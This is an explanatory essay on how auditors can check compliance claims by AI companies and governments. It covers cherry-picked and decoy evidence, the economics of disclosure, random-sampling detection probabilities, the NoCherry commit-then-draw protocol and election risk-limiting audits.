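# Verifying a Powerful Actor's Compliance Claims: Cherry-Picked Samples, Decoy Data and the Defences Auditors Have

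## What an audit has to establish

Verifying compliance means checking whether an organisation keeps a rule it has accepted or a promise it has made. Financial auditors check companies, and nuclear inspectors check governments. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has studied how anyone might check the developers and operators of artificial intelligence (AI). The audited party is the organisation whose claim is being checked, and the auditor is whoever checks it. Cryptographers and arms control specialists call them the prover and the verifier.

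The audited party usually holds most of the evidence. Auditors can do some checking without its help, using what *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations. These methods can show broadly what a state is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and power, but they can't reliably show what its computers run. To check that, the auditor needs cooperation, and so depends on records, files and buildings that belong to the party under suspicion.

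Suppose an AI company sells a chatbot to businesses and promises not to train its models on anything those customers type. A regulator asks for proof, and the company sends 500 training files. The auditor reads every one and finds web pages, licensed books and computer code, but no customer conversations.

The auditor has now learned something about 500 files, but the promise covers the whole population, which is every file the company has ever used to train a model, wherever the file sits and whichever subsidiary owns it. The company probably keeps a catalogue of its training data and may hand over a copy. This catalogue is the declared inventory, the audited party's own list of what the population contains. If the auditor picks files from the catalogue, it is also the sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws the sample. The auditor could instead use a different frame, such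 as the storage system's log of files read during training. The log would still come from the company's machines, but the company would not have written it for the audit.

In the example, the company chose the files instead of the auditor. Suppose the catalogue lists 200,000 files, and 3,000 of them contain customer conversations. A random draw of 500 would almost certainly have included at least one of the 3,000, but an employee who knows where the conversations are can fill the folder from the other 197,000. This is cherry-picking, in which every item is genuine but someone chose it because it looks compliant. The folder may instead contain decoys, which are items made or altered for the audit and passed off as real, such as a copy of a training file with the customer conversations removed. Or the 3,000 files may never have been listed in the catalogue.

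The promise is also a negative one, so a single customer conversation in the training data would refute it, but no number of clean files would prove it. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof among the basic challenges of checking AI agreements.

### Four questions

To get from the folder to the promise, the auditor has to answer four separate questions:

1. Is each item shown genuine? Did the company really train on these 500 files, in this form?
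2. Do the items shown represent the inventory? Would the rest of the catalogue look the same?
3. Is the inventory complete for the sites the auditor knows about? Did the company's known data centres train on anything that the catalogue leaves out?
4. Are any sites or legal entities missing altogether? Does a subsidiary, a contractor or a rented data centre do training of which the auditor has never heard?

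Cherry-picking undermines only the representativeness of a sample. The files are real, the catalogue may be complete, and the company may have only one site. The auditor's mistake is to assume that the files in the folder are typical of the whole catalogue.

A decoy defeats genuineness, and can do so even when the auditor chose the item, if the company has time to alter the file between the request and the delivery. Better selection alone therefore does not prevent decoys. The auditor also needs a way to check that the file delivered is the one that went into the model.

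An omission falls under one of the last two questions, depending on where the missing item is. If the company trained on customer conversations in its main data centre but left the job out of the catalogue, the inventory is incomplete for a known site. If a subsidiary did the training on machines rented in its own name, the auditor could account for every hour of work in the main data centre and still miss it.

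Good answers to some of these questions do not make up for a missing answer to another. An auditor could draw files at random from the catalogue, prove that each is authentic, and still be wrong about the company if the catalogue is incomplete.

People who design inspections often group the four under two properties of a declaration, correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. Genuineness bears on the correctness of the items the auditor sees, and representativeness on the correctness of those the auditor does not get to. The questions about known sites and missing sites bear on completeness. A declaration can easily have one property without the other. If a company lists all 200,000 files but labels the customer conversations "public forum posts", its declaration is complete but incorrect. The declaration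 would be correct but incomplete if the company described 197,000 files truthfully and left out the rest.

Correctness and completeness also call for different evidence. An auditor can test correctness by examining the items on the list more closely, but testing completeness requires information from outside the list, because the auditor can't examine an item that was left off.

### The same division for AI computing

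*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this division to rules on large AI systems. It starts from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under the proposed scheme, organisations with large amounts of AI computing would report in confidence which clusters of chips they own and what they use them for, and the auditor would check that these declarations are correct and complete.

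The population in the chatbot example was files. In this scheme, it is all the computing for AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Baker and colleagues chose to count chips and their use because the alternatives are harder to count. Electricity has too many other uses. Chips on that scale fill buildings, but data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a search for them would have to be far more intrusive.

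They split the task into four subgoals, each of which guards against a particular way of breaking the rules.

| Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | What the auditor confirms | The violation it guards against | Nearest of the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses are accurate: the training runs, the answers to users and any non-AI jobs happened as described | A false declaration | Is each item genuine? |
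| 1.B | Declared uses have the required properties | An honest declaration of something forbidden, which the auditor fails to notice | None; this is the test of the rule itself |
| 2.A | Known clusters are fully accounted for | An unreported job on reported chips | Is the inventory complete for known sites? |
| 2.B | No hidden AI data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist | A job on unreported chips | Are sites or entities missing? |

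The subgoals match the four questions closely but not exactly. Representativeness has no subgoal of its own. It matters whenever the auditor checks only a fraction of what the audited party has declared, which is common because existing and proposed methods often rely on random sampling. Conversely, subgoal 1.B covers a failure that doesn't involve faked or selected evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that openly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences and hopes nobody spots them. In the chatbot case, the equivalent would be an auditor who examines a folder of customer conversations and mistakes them for something else.

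If all four claims are true, the audited party has made no large-scale use of AI computing that breaks the rules. In practice, an auditor will be less than certain of each claim and has to decide how much confidence is enough.

Because the conclusion depends on all four claims, the audit is about as strong as its weakest check. A party with something to hide will choose the route where detection is least likely. Suppose an auditor would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, a forbidden property 90% of the time and an unreported job on known chips 80% of the time, but would find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. The whole audit then has roughly a 20% chance of finding at least one violation if violations exist, and better checks on declared work would not raise that chance.

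Baker and colleagues note that this rule of thumb assumes no practical cost pushes the violator towards a riskier route, though a secret data centre is expensive to build. The rule also does not account for a violator splitting unreported work between known and hidden chips so that each part stays below the size that would count as large. They suggest adding a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole.

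The scheme would not settle the chatbot company's promise, because a violation could be too small to detect. Baker and colleagues say their methods should be able to verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about 100% of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing. "We never train on customers' data" is a claim about 100% of the data. A few thousand conversations might make up a tiny part of a training run, so an auditor could account for the whole run to within a few per cent and still miss them.

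### What the auditor has to keep track of

Naci Cankaya works on verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists Cankaya as a research affiliate. One example in Cankaya's *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is close to the chatbot case: a cloud provider says it does not train AI on its customers' data. Cankaya proposes a purpose-built machine that would read the provider's training data and the saved copies of its models, and would reveal only whether the claim is true. Because the machine would keep the provider's secrets, Cankaya argues, refusing to take part would amount to a confession.

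Such a machine protects secrecy, but it can't stop the prover from choosing which data to show, because it can only read what someone loads into it. Cankaya acknowledges this limit and writes that a key question for the auditor is "where ground truth comes from". Screening only data that the prover picked exposes the auditor to cherry-picking and decoys. The auditor therefore has to track where the AI hardware is, where the secret data originates and is stored, and how the institution is legally structured.

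Knowing where the data originates helps show that a file is genuine, because the auditor can trace it from its source instead of taking it from a folder. Knowing where the hardware is narrows down where training could have happened. The legal structure matters because a promise binds only the company that made it, so a company can truthfully say it doesn't train on customers' data while a sister company does.

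The post is a short piece of advocacy. Cankaya treats the weakness of hand-picked data as obvious, which it more or less is, and does not explain how an auditor would do this tracking beyond admitting that it is "not a small ask". The post is more exact about the limits of existing tools. Cankaya counts zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way of proving a statement about data without showing the data, among the pieces that are ready to use, but only where the data is small in volume, a program can interpret it, and someone has already established that it is authentic. The proof itself does not show that the data is genuine. *If you can't trust then verify* describes, for general readers, a later proposal by Cankaya in which the auditor, not the operator, always chooses which of a data centre's outputs to examine.

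### Why auditors rarely see everything

Most of these difficulties would shrink if the auditor could copy every disk and take as long as needed to read it. Audited parties seldom allow this, often for good reasons.

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason. The weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) and the algorithms behind them make up much of a leading AI company's value, and a competitor who obtained them would gain much of that value at once. Privacy is another reason. An auditor who searched the chatbot company's files for customer conversations would end up reading any that were there.

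National security makes access even harder when the audited party is a state or a company that works for one. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for sensitive work, and that agreements may have to cover some of it. They describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to demonstrate compliance is believed to make a state less safe. They call this trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

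These objections are stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of who owns which AI data centres reveals much less than a record of what the data centres do, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An auditor may therefore get a list of sites fairly easily and meet most of the resistance when asking what happens inside them. The auditor would still need much more evidence to know that the list is complete.

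Several proposals aim to give the auditor access without exposing the audited party's secrets, using computers that both sides have inspected and that take in a lot of information but output only a verdict. Baker and colleagues note that the more of its tests the auditor discloses to reassure the audited party, the easier it becomes to pass them while breaking the rule. One reader of Cankaya's post commented that a sufficiently paranoid organisation will see any outsider with access to its systems as a risk, and that those who propose the access often have to show the risk is worth taking. Many of the devices in these proposals did not yet exist when Baker and colleagues surveyed them in 2025. Without them, an auditor sees only part of the evidence, and the audited party often has a say in what that part includes.

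## What evidence chosen by the audited party can prove

Suppose a company holds 100 records and says that all of them follow a rule, but 30 break it. If the auditor draws 10 records at random, the chance that all 10 are clean is about 0.023. If the company picks the 10, it can raise that chance to 1 by choosing only from its 70 clean records.

A result supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If nobody had broken the rule, any 10 records would be clean. A compliant company is therefore about 44 times as likely to produce a clean random sample as the one with 30 violations. An auditor who initially thought the two equally probable should now put the chance of 30 violations at about 2%. A clean sample chosen by the company is equally likely in either case, so it should leave the auditor's estimate at 50%.

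| Violations among the 100 records | Chance that 10 random records are all clean | Chance that 10 records picked by the company are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.023 | 1 |
| 90 | about 1 in 17 trillion | 1 |
| 91 or more | 0 | 0 |

As the last row shows, the chosen sample does limit the number of violations. If the 10 clean records are genuine, at most 90 of the 100 can break the rule. The company can prove more only by handing over more records. Handing over 71 clean records would show that at most 29 break the rule, and proving its actual claim would require handing over all 100. This works only if the auditor knows that there are 100 records. If the company might have another 500 that it never listed, no number of clean records limits how many violations there could be.

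### Reading something into silence

The auditor in this example ignored the 90 records that the company withheld. Two economics papers from 1981 show how much an auditor could, under the right conditions, infer from a company's choice to withhold records.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller is allowed to stay silent or be vague, but not to lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by stating the true number.

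A company that hands over 10 clean records out of 100 proves only that at least 10 are clean. A sceptical auditor would count the 90 withheld records as violations. If the company had only 30 violations, it would hand over its other 60 clean records too, to avoid being judged to have 90. The auditor would then correctly assume that the remaining 30 records break the rule. Economists call this process unravelling. Among the companies that keep quiet, the best one always gains by disclosing its clean records, which lowers the auditor's opinion of the rest, until only the worst has nothing to gain.

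*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a salesman who can conceal data about a product, but can't misreport it, gains nothing by hiding anything that matters to a rational buyer's decision. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full truth would. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average over all the situations in which the salesman would make the same report. If no product is underestimated and the average is exactly right, no product can be overestimated either.

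### Where the argument fails

Milgrom points out that this assumes the buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." An auditor who could verify that statement would already have solved most of the completeness problem. Milgrom suggests a model in which the amount of data is uncertain and unverifiable, but leaves it to others to develop.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Dye's answer was that investors can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

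Suppose a regulator asks companies for the result of an internal safety test, scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Half of the companies have run the test, and the other half cannot prove that they haven't. Each company wants the regulator's estimate of its score to be as high as possible. In equilibrium, companies that scored above about 41 report the result and the others say nothing. Out of every 100 companies, 50 are silent because they have no result and about 21 because their result is poor. The regulator can't tell them apart, and its best estimate for any silent company is about 41. If nine in ten companies had run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 24. A rule that every company must run the test and keep the result would remove this excuse for silence, provided the regulator could tell whether companies had obeyed it.

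Losses from disclosure have a similar effect, even when everyone knows that the evidence exists. Suppose that all the companies have run the test, but that publishing the result gives away something worth 10 points to them. Companies with scores below 20 then stay silent, because they would lose more by publishing than they would gain from a better opinion. If the loss were above 50 points, even a company with a perfect score would stay silent. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find the same pattern in a model of a manager facing investors who have information of their own. The manager discloses only sufficiently good news, whether the obstacle is a loss from disclosure or doubt that the manager knows anything. An AI developer asked for training data faces losses of this kind, since the data may contain trade secrets or private conversations.

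Some evidence is also impractical to verify. Grossman's example is a doctor who could prove a contribution to the study of ulcers only by putting the patient through about four years of medical school. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" in a few seconds, but nobody could check it. Grossman's remedy is a warranty that pays out on an easily observed event, such as a car breaking down. The equivalent in an audit would be a promise by the audited party to pay a large penalty if a violation came to light. This would deter only violations that are likely to be discovered, which hidden ones often aren't.

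Forgery does more damage than any of these because it defeats the first step of the argument. A company with 30 violations could supply 100 clean records, 30 of them decoys, and look exactly like a company with no violations. The auditor's scepticism about withheld records would not help, because no records would appear to be missing.

### A laboratory test

Unravelling also depends on readers who assume the worst when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this, using a simple game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acts on what the sender has or has not disclosed. They also asked players for their beliefs, to compare what players did with what they expected.

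Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, contrary to the theory's prediction of full disclosure. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct. Receivers acted largely in line with their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their decisions.

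The senders expected leniency and got it, so misunderstanding the game does not fully explain their choices. Professional auditors should be more suspicious than laboratory volunteers, and they can adopt a written rule that missing evidence counts against the audited party. But the players needed feedback to correct their mistakes, and auditors may get little of it, because an auditor who accepts a folder of good records may never learn what was in the others.

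### When a chosen sample beats a random one

Auditors should arguably sometimes prefer selected evidence to a random sample. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a reader who sees randomly chosen observations with one who sees the same number of observations, picked as the highest from a larger batch. The second reader knows the size of the batch and how the observations were picked. Whether that reader is better or worse off than the first depends on the shape of the distribution of random error in the observations.

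One application is an exam in which candidates may choose their questions. In the French *agrégation*, which selects teachers, candidates draw a couple of subjects and pick the one they prefer. Suppose that each answer reflects the candidate's ability plus a random error, that the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the candidate knows which answer would be best. If the examiner picks one question at random, the mark's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the candidate picks the best of ten, the mark will be about 1.54 too high on average, but the examiner can subtract that. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only about 0.59, which makes the mark about as accurate as the average of three random answers.

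The gain comes from the thin upper tail of the normal distribution. Very large positive errors are rare, so the best of ten answers tends to land in a narrow range. With exponential errors, which have a thicker upper tail, the best of ten is more scattered than a single random answer, with a standard deviation of about 1.24 instead of 1. Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition for a single observation. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is no larger than x, so that the highest of k errors has distribution F(x)^k. A larger k helps the reader if −log F is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, and hurts if that logarithm never curves downwards. The Gumbel distribution lies on the boundary, where selection only shifts the observation upwards by a known amount.

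This result is correct and rather surprising, but most compliance audits don't meet its conditions. In the model, every observation is a noisy reading of one shared quantity, such as a candidate's ability. A candidate's best answer is informative because ability affects all of the answers. A company's cleanest record, however, is almost no evidence about its dirtiest, which determines whether the company has kept a promise that no record breaks the rule. Compliance records also tend to be pass or fail. The best 10 of 100 such records are all passes unless more than 90 are violations, and a pass shows no margin of compliance from which to infer anything about the other records. Di Tillio and colleagues note that an earlier model of theirs with two-valued errors violates an assumption on which these results rest.

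The reader also has to know how many items the audited party chose from, which is often what the auditor is trying to find out. A little uncertainty about this number does little harm where selection helps, but Di Tillio and colleagues warn that greater uncertainty tends to hurt the reader. A reader who doesn't realise that the items were selected does even worse. As the number of items to choose from grows, this reader ends up accepting almost every time and does no better than someone with no evidence.

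How a company selects its results affects how much they can prove. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, with normal errors, the highest result from a known batch is more informative than a random one, but a result drawn from those that passed an internal threshold is less informative. An auditor who sees only a set of good results may not be able to tell which method the company used.

Some audits could come closer to the model. Suppose an AI developer ran the same test ten times, an outside party logged every run, and the developer then reported its best score. A reader who understood the variation between runs could correct for that choice. But the auditor could usually just ask for all ten scores, since they were all logged.

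### Is refusal a confession?

Cankaya's argument that refusing a safe verification method amounts to a confession is a form of unravelling. An honest organisation may normally withhold evidence to protect legitimate secrets. But if the method demonstrably exposes none of those secrets, an honest organisation loses nothing by agreeing and gains the auditor's trust, so only an organisation with something to hide would refuse.

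Put this way, the argument is close to valid. It removes one of the main drawbacks of disclosure, and because the auditor asks for a specific test, the organisation can't pretend it has nothing to disclose. Cankaya's best example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Exchanges had said they couldn't prove they held their customers' money without exposing private data and trading strategies. A cryptographic method then let customers check that an exchange had counted their balances, without showing them anyone else's. By Cankaya's account, the exchange Kraken adopted it and FTX ignored it, and when FTX collapsed in 2022 it turned out to have spent billions of dollars of customers' deposits.

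How much a refusal proves depends on how often honest organisations refuse, which the FTX case can't show. Suppose that one organisation in ten is cheating and that 90% of cheats would refuse a given test. If only 5% of honest organisations would refuse it, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 67%. If 60% of honest organisations would refuse, the probability rises only to 14%. To estimate the rate among honest organisations, one would have to count the solvent exchanges that also failed to adopt the method. Cankaya instead offers a handful of cases chosen to support the argument, which is the kind of evidence the post warns against. One of them, about nuclear warheads, describes what a refusal would mean but doesn't report one. Another concerns fossil fuel companies that resisted continuous monitoring on their sites, but that method has costs.

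An honest organisation can have several reasons to refuse a verification method. The method may be unproven, and the organisation may fear that a faulty device will lead to a false accusation. The method may be expensive, or take engineers and computers away from other work. It may also leak trade secrets, and a leak can't be undone. Cankaya's condition covers leaks by requiring that the method *demonstrably* protect the secrets, but someone has to judge whether that has been shown. The organisation and the auditor may honestly disagree about that, or about which secrets are legitimate.

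The method may not exist for the cases that matter most to AI. The post's first two examples are the cloud provider's promise about customers' data and a government's claim that its surveillance targets only suspects named in warrants. One commenter doubted that anyone could in practice prove either claim in zero knowledge. The commenter wrote that the proof would need too much secret data, doubted that anyone could express the claims as the fixed computation it requires, and called proving cryptocurrency balances "very, very much easy mode" by comparison. This objection applies to cryptographic proofs and does not rule out the purpose-built machine that Cankaya has in mind for the cloud provider. But nobody has built that machine, so a company's refusal to use it can't count as a confession.

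Cankaya partly anticipates this and falls back on a weaker claim. Where no method exists yet, it is a warning sign if an organisation shows no interest in helping to build one, or calls a method unworkable when others can easily show that it works. The second sign seems to be real evidence, because the organisation has given a false excuse. Lack of interest is much weaker evidence, because small and busy organisations often decline to fund research, while a cheat with a large budget could fund it generously and gain some goodwill.

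Treating a refusal to take the test as evidence of cheating also assumes that a cheat would fail it. If the cloud provider chooses which files the machine reads, a provider that had trained on customers' data could pass and would have no reason to refuse. Refusals would then come mainly from honest providers that found the test too costly or too risky, and the auditor would suspect the wrong companies. The auditor therefore has to take the choice of data away from the provider before drawing conclusions from a refusal.

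## Random samples that neither side controls

Having the auditor choose the sample, rather than the audited party, works only if everyone trusts the auditor. Otherwise, outsiders may suspect that the two sides agreed on the selection in advance, and the audited party may suspect the auditor of picking the worst items and presenting them as typical. A random draw that neither side can steer avoids both suspicions. It also lets the auditor calculate the detection probability, the chance that an audit finds at least one violation if violations exist.

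### How much a random sample finds

Suppose that k of the n items in a population are bad and that the auditor examines m items drawn at random. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m items from n. Of these equally likely samples, C(n − k, m) contain no bad item, so the detection probability is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m).

For the company with 30 violations among 100 records, a random sample of 10 gives P = 0.977.

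A simpler formula is nearly as accurate when bad items are a small share of the population. Let p = m/n be the sampling rate. Any one bad item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − p. If the bad items were independent, all k would stay out with probability (1 − p)^k, so P is roughly 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, and a sample of 100, the exact formula gives 0.653 and the simpler one 0.651.

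Random samples are good at ruling out widespread violations. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% confident that less than 1% of a very large population is bad. If exactly 1% were bad, each draw would be clean with probability 0.99, and 299 draws would all be clean with probability 0.99^299, just under 0.05. So 299 clean draws are enough. The size of the population hardly matters, because 299 draws would be enough for a million items or a billion, and a population of 1,000 would still need 258. A shortcut for estimating the number of draws is to divide 3 by the rate to be ruled out. Ricou and Epstein (2026) use this shortcut in *Don't look now* to plan audits of American records of lead water pipes.

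The shortcut applies only if the auditor finds nothing wrong. Ricou and Epstein expect some of the pipe records to be mistaken, so their audit also has to estimate how many are. That takes a larger sample. To estimate a rate with a standard error of one percentage point, an auditor may need as many as 2,500 draws.

Random samples often miss rare violations. If a population contains only one bad item, a 10% sample will miss it nine times out of ten, however large the population is. To have a 95% chance of finding that item, the auditor would have to examine 95% of the population.

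The chatbot company's catalogue lists 200,000 training files. If 3,000 of them contain customer conversations, a random sample of 500 has about a 99.9% chance of including at least one. If only 20 do, the chance falls to about 5%, and raising it to 95% would take a sample of about 28,000 files. If only one does, a 95% chance would take a sample of 190,000. A random sample can therefore give good evidence that the company rarely trains on customers' data, but to support the claim that it never does, the auditor has to read almost every file.

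Both formulas also assume that the auditor recognises every bad item in the sample. If the auditor recognises each one only with probability d, the simpler formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^k. In the example with 10 bad items and a 10% sample, an auditor who recognises half of the bad items they see has a 40% chance of finding at least one, compared with 65% for an auditor who recognises them all.

### When a modest chance of detection is enough

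A 10% chance of detection may still keep the audited party honest if the penalty is large. Suppose cheating brings a gain G and the audit detects it with probability P. A detected cheat keeps the gain but pays a penalty R. The average return from cheating is then G − PR, which is negative when PR exceeds G. If P is 10%, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, assume instead that a detected cheat also loses the gain. The average return from cheating is then (1 − P)G − PR, and honesty is at least as good when P ≥ G/(G + R). This requires a penalty of nine times the gain at a detection probability of 10%, and 19 times at 5%. If the authority only takes back the gain, R is zero and cheating is profitable on average unless detection is certain.

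The penalty also has to grow with the amount of cheating, and real penalties often don't. A state that overstates its lead pipes can claim more federal money for each extra pipe, but as Ricou and Epstein point out, the law caps the penalty per violation. A state that exaggerates enough could therefore gain more than it loses in penalties.

Cryptographers call someone who makes this kind of calculation a covert adversary. They traditionally designed their protocols against semi-honest opponents, who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and malicious ones, who will do anything. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* added a third type, who is willing to cheat in any way, but only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. They had in mind companies and institutions that can't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

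A protocol is secure against such an adversary with deterrence factor ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. Aumann and Lindell's protocol is a spot check. One party sends two encrypted copies of a program, and the other opens one at random to check that it is correct. A party that tampers with one copy has a 50% chance of being caught. If it sends ten copies and the other party opens nine, the chance rises to 90%.

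The definition took several attempts. It could not require the protocol to catch every adversary with probability ε, because someone who cheats in only 1% of runs can be caught in at most 1% of runs. So ε has to be the probability of detection given that cheating occurs. Auditors face the same difficulty in judging their own record, because few detected violations may mean that the audit deters cheating or that it fails to detect it.

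Cheating can still succeed under this definition, and an adversary that is not caught keeps whatever it gained. That may be acceptable when the auditor is checking a company that expects to be in business next year, but the definition offers little protection against a government that is about to abandon an agreement anyway.

### Fixing the data before the draw

The detection probability means little if the audited party can influence the draw, or can change the data once it knows which items the auditor will inspect. The standard remedy is for the audited party to commit to its data before the sample is drawn. Karamuk and colleagues at the company Forest AI built a protocol called NoCherry on this principle. They apply it mainly to private AI benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that their owners keep secret so that developers can't train models on them. This secrecy also prevents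 outsiders from checking the quality of the questions.

In the chatbot case, the protocol would run as follows:

1. The company commits to its files. It computes a hash of each one, which is a short string that comes out completely different if anyone alters the file. It mixes a secret random value into each hash, so that outsiders can't test guesses about the contents. It then signs the list of hashes, together with the sampling rate and the number of the current round of a randomness beacon, a public source that emits random values on a schedule.
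2. The company registers the signed list with several servers that have independent operators. Each server records the arrival time by its own clock. It rejects the list if the beacon value that will decide the sample is already out, or due within a second.
3. Everyone waits for the deciding value, which the beacon emits two rounds after the round named in the list. NoCherry uses a beacon called drand quicknet, which emits a value every three seconds, so the wait is between three and six seconds.
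4. A fixed calculation combines the beacon value with a hash of the whole list to produce the sample. Each server signs a receipt that records the list, its time of arrival and the selection.
5. The company reveals the selected files and the secret values that went into their hashes.
6. The auditor checks the signatures, times and beacon value, repeats the calculation, and confirms that each file matches its hash. Anyone else with the receipts and files can do the same, even if the servers no longer exist.

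The order of the steps protects both sides. The company can't prepare decoys for the selected files, because it fixed all the files before anyone knew which ones would be selected, and the auditor can't single out particular files. Nobody can predict the beacon value unless a large enough group of the beacon's operators conspires. The servers are there to stop the company from writing a list after seeing the value and backdating it.

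The draw can select a fixed number of files or give each file an independent chance of selection. The exact detection formula applies to the first method and the simpler formula to the second. Their results can differ noticeably for small samples. If half of 100 items are bad and the sampling rate is 1%, Karamuk and colleagues calculate a detection probability of 0.5 for a fixed number and 0.395 for independent chances. The independent draw does worse because more than a third of the time it selects nothing.

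### Missing items and repeated draws

Suppose the draw selects 500 files and the company produces 490, saying the other ten were corrupted. If the auditor accepts this and judges the company on the 490, the company regains control over the sample, because it can withhold any file and claim it was corrupted. Karamuk and colleagues therefore count a selected item that the company doesn't produce as a failure rather than as missing data, much as accounting standards do with a selected item that the auditor can't examine. An honest company with poor backups may fail its audit under this rule, but it can reduce that risk by checking that its files still open before it commits to them.

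A company could also get round the protocol by drawing more than one sample. It could shuffle the list or add a dummy file, which gives a new commitment and so a new sample. If it registers five versions and shows the auditor only the one with the best draw, every receipt will still be valid. If a single draw includes a bad item with probability P, the chance that at least one of g draws includes none is 1 − P^g.

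| Bad items among 1,000 | Chance of escaping one 10% draw | Chance of escaping with the best of five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

Repeated draws also undermine deterrence. With one bad item, five hidden attempts reduce the probability of detection from one in ten to one in 100,000. The minimum penalty needed to deter cheating then rises from nine times the gain to 99,999 times.

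NoCherry prevents this by giving each audit a single name. The auditor and the company agree in advance on the name and on a list of servers, all of which must provide receipts. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, so one honest server on the list is enough to prevent a second valid draw.

The company learns the selection as soon as the beacon value appears, so it could still try to abandon the draw by claiming that a server had crashed and asking to start again under a new name. The auditor should therefore query the servers directly to find which commitment they hold under the agreed name. The audit must use that commitment, and the company fails if it doesn't complete the audit. If a server really does crash, the company may fail through no fault of its own.

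All this depends on the auditor not letting a company take part under more than one name. A company can create as many signing keys as it likes, so if it could use each one to pose as a new participant, it could draw samples as often as it wanted. Someone has to tie each key to a real organisation, and NoCherry leaves that to whoever runs the audit.

### What the NoCherry experiments tested

The experiments mostly concern whether multiple servers use the same beacon value. If a list reaches one server just before a value appears and another just after, the two may use different values and select different samples. Karamuk and colleagues ran three servers on a local test system, connected them to the live beacon and deliberately staggered the messages. When each server chose the next available value for itself, they disagreed in 211 of 420 trials. When the signed list specified the beacon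 round, the servers accepted 807 submissions and never disagreed on the value.

Fixing the round means servers have to reject lists that arrive late. All three servers accepted the list in only 39 of 70 trials when the company's software relied on a public relay for the beacon's latest round number, which was often out of date. When the software checked that number against the computer's own clock, all three accepted the list in 126 of 140 trials. A laptop took only a fifth of a second to commit to 100,000 items it had already hashed.

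These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not how well the scheme works against a determined cheat or over a slow international connection. The security arguments are only proof sketches. They assume that the standard cryptographic tools are secure, that too few beacon operators collude to matter, and that at least one of the required servers reports arrival times honestly. Karamuk and colleagues admit that the honest-timing assumption is "close to the property one would like to prove". They plan to use NoCherry for a video benchmark shared between several institutions, but have no results from it yet.

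Repeated audits also reduce privacy. If an auditor draws a new random 10% of the same data each time, seven audits will on average expose just over half of it.

### Ballots and dice

Election officials were committing first and drawing the sample afterwards well before NoCherry. In a risk-limiting audit, they check a random sample of paper ballots against the reported result, and keep drawing until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong result survives the audit. Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026, and its secretary of state's office counted 16 states that already used such audits, as Radcliffe (2026) reported in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*.

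The draw needs a sampling frame, which election officials call a ballot manifest. It lists each batch of ballots and how many it holds. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), each county must keep its manifest independently of the voting system. By the tenth day after the election, the county uploads the manifest and its hash. Counties whose machines can export a record of each ballot upload those records too. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a number of at least 20 digits. A computer program uses that number to select the ballots to inspect. Sealed containers and custody records help show whether anyone has tampered with the paper ballots, as the hash does for the files.

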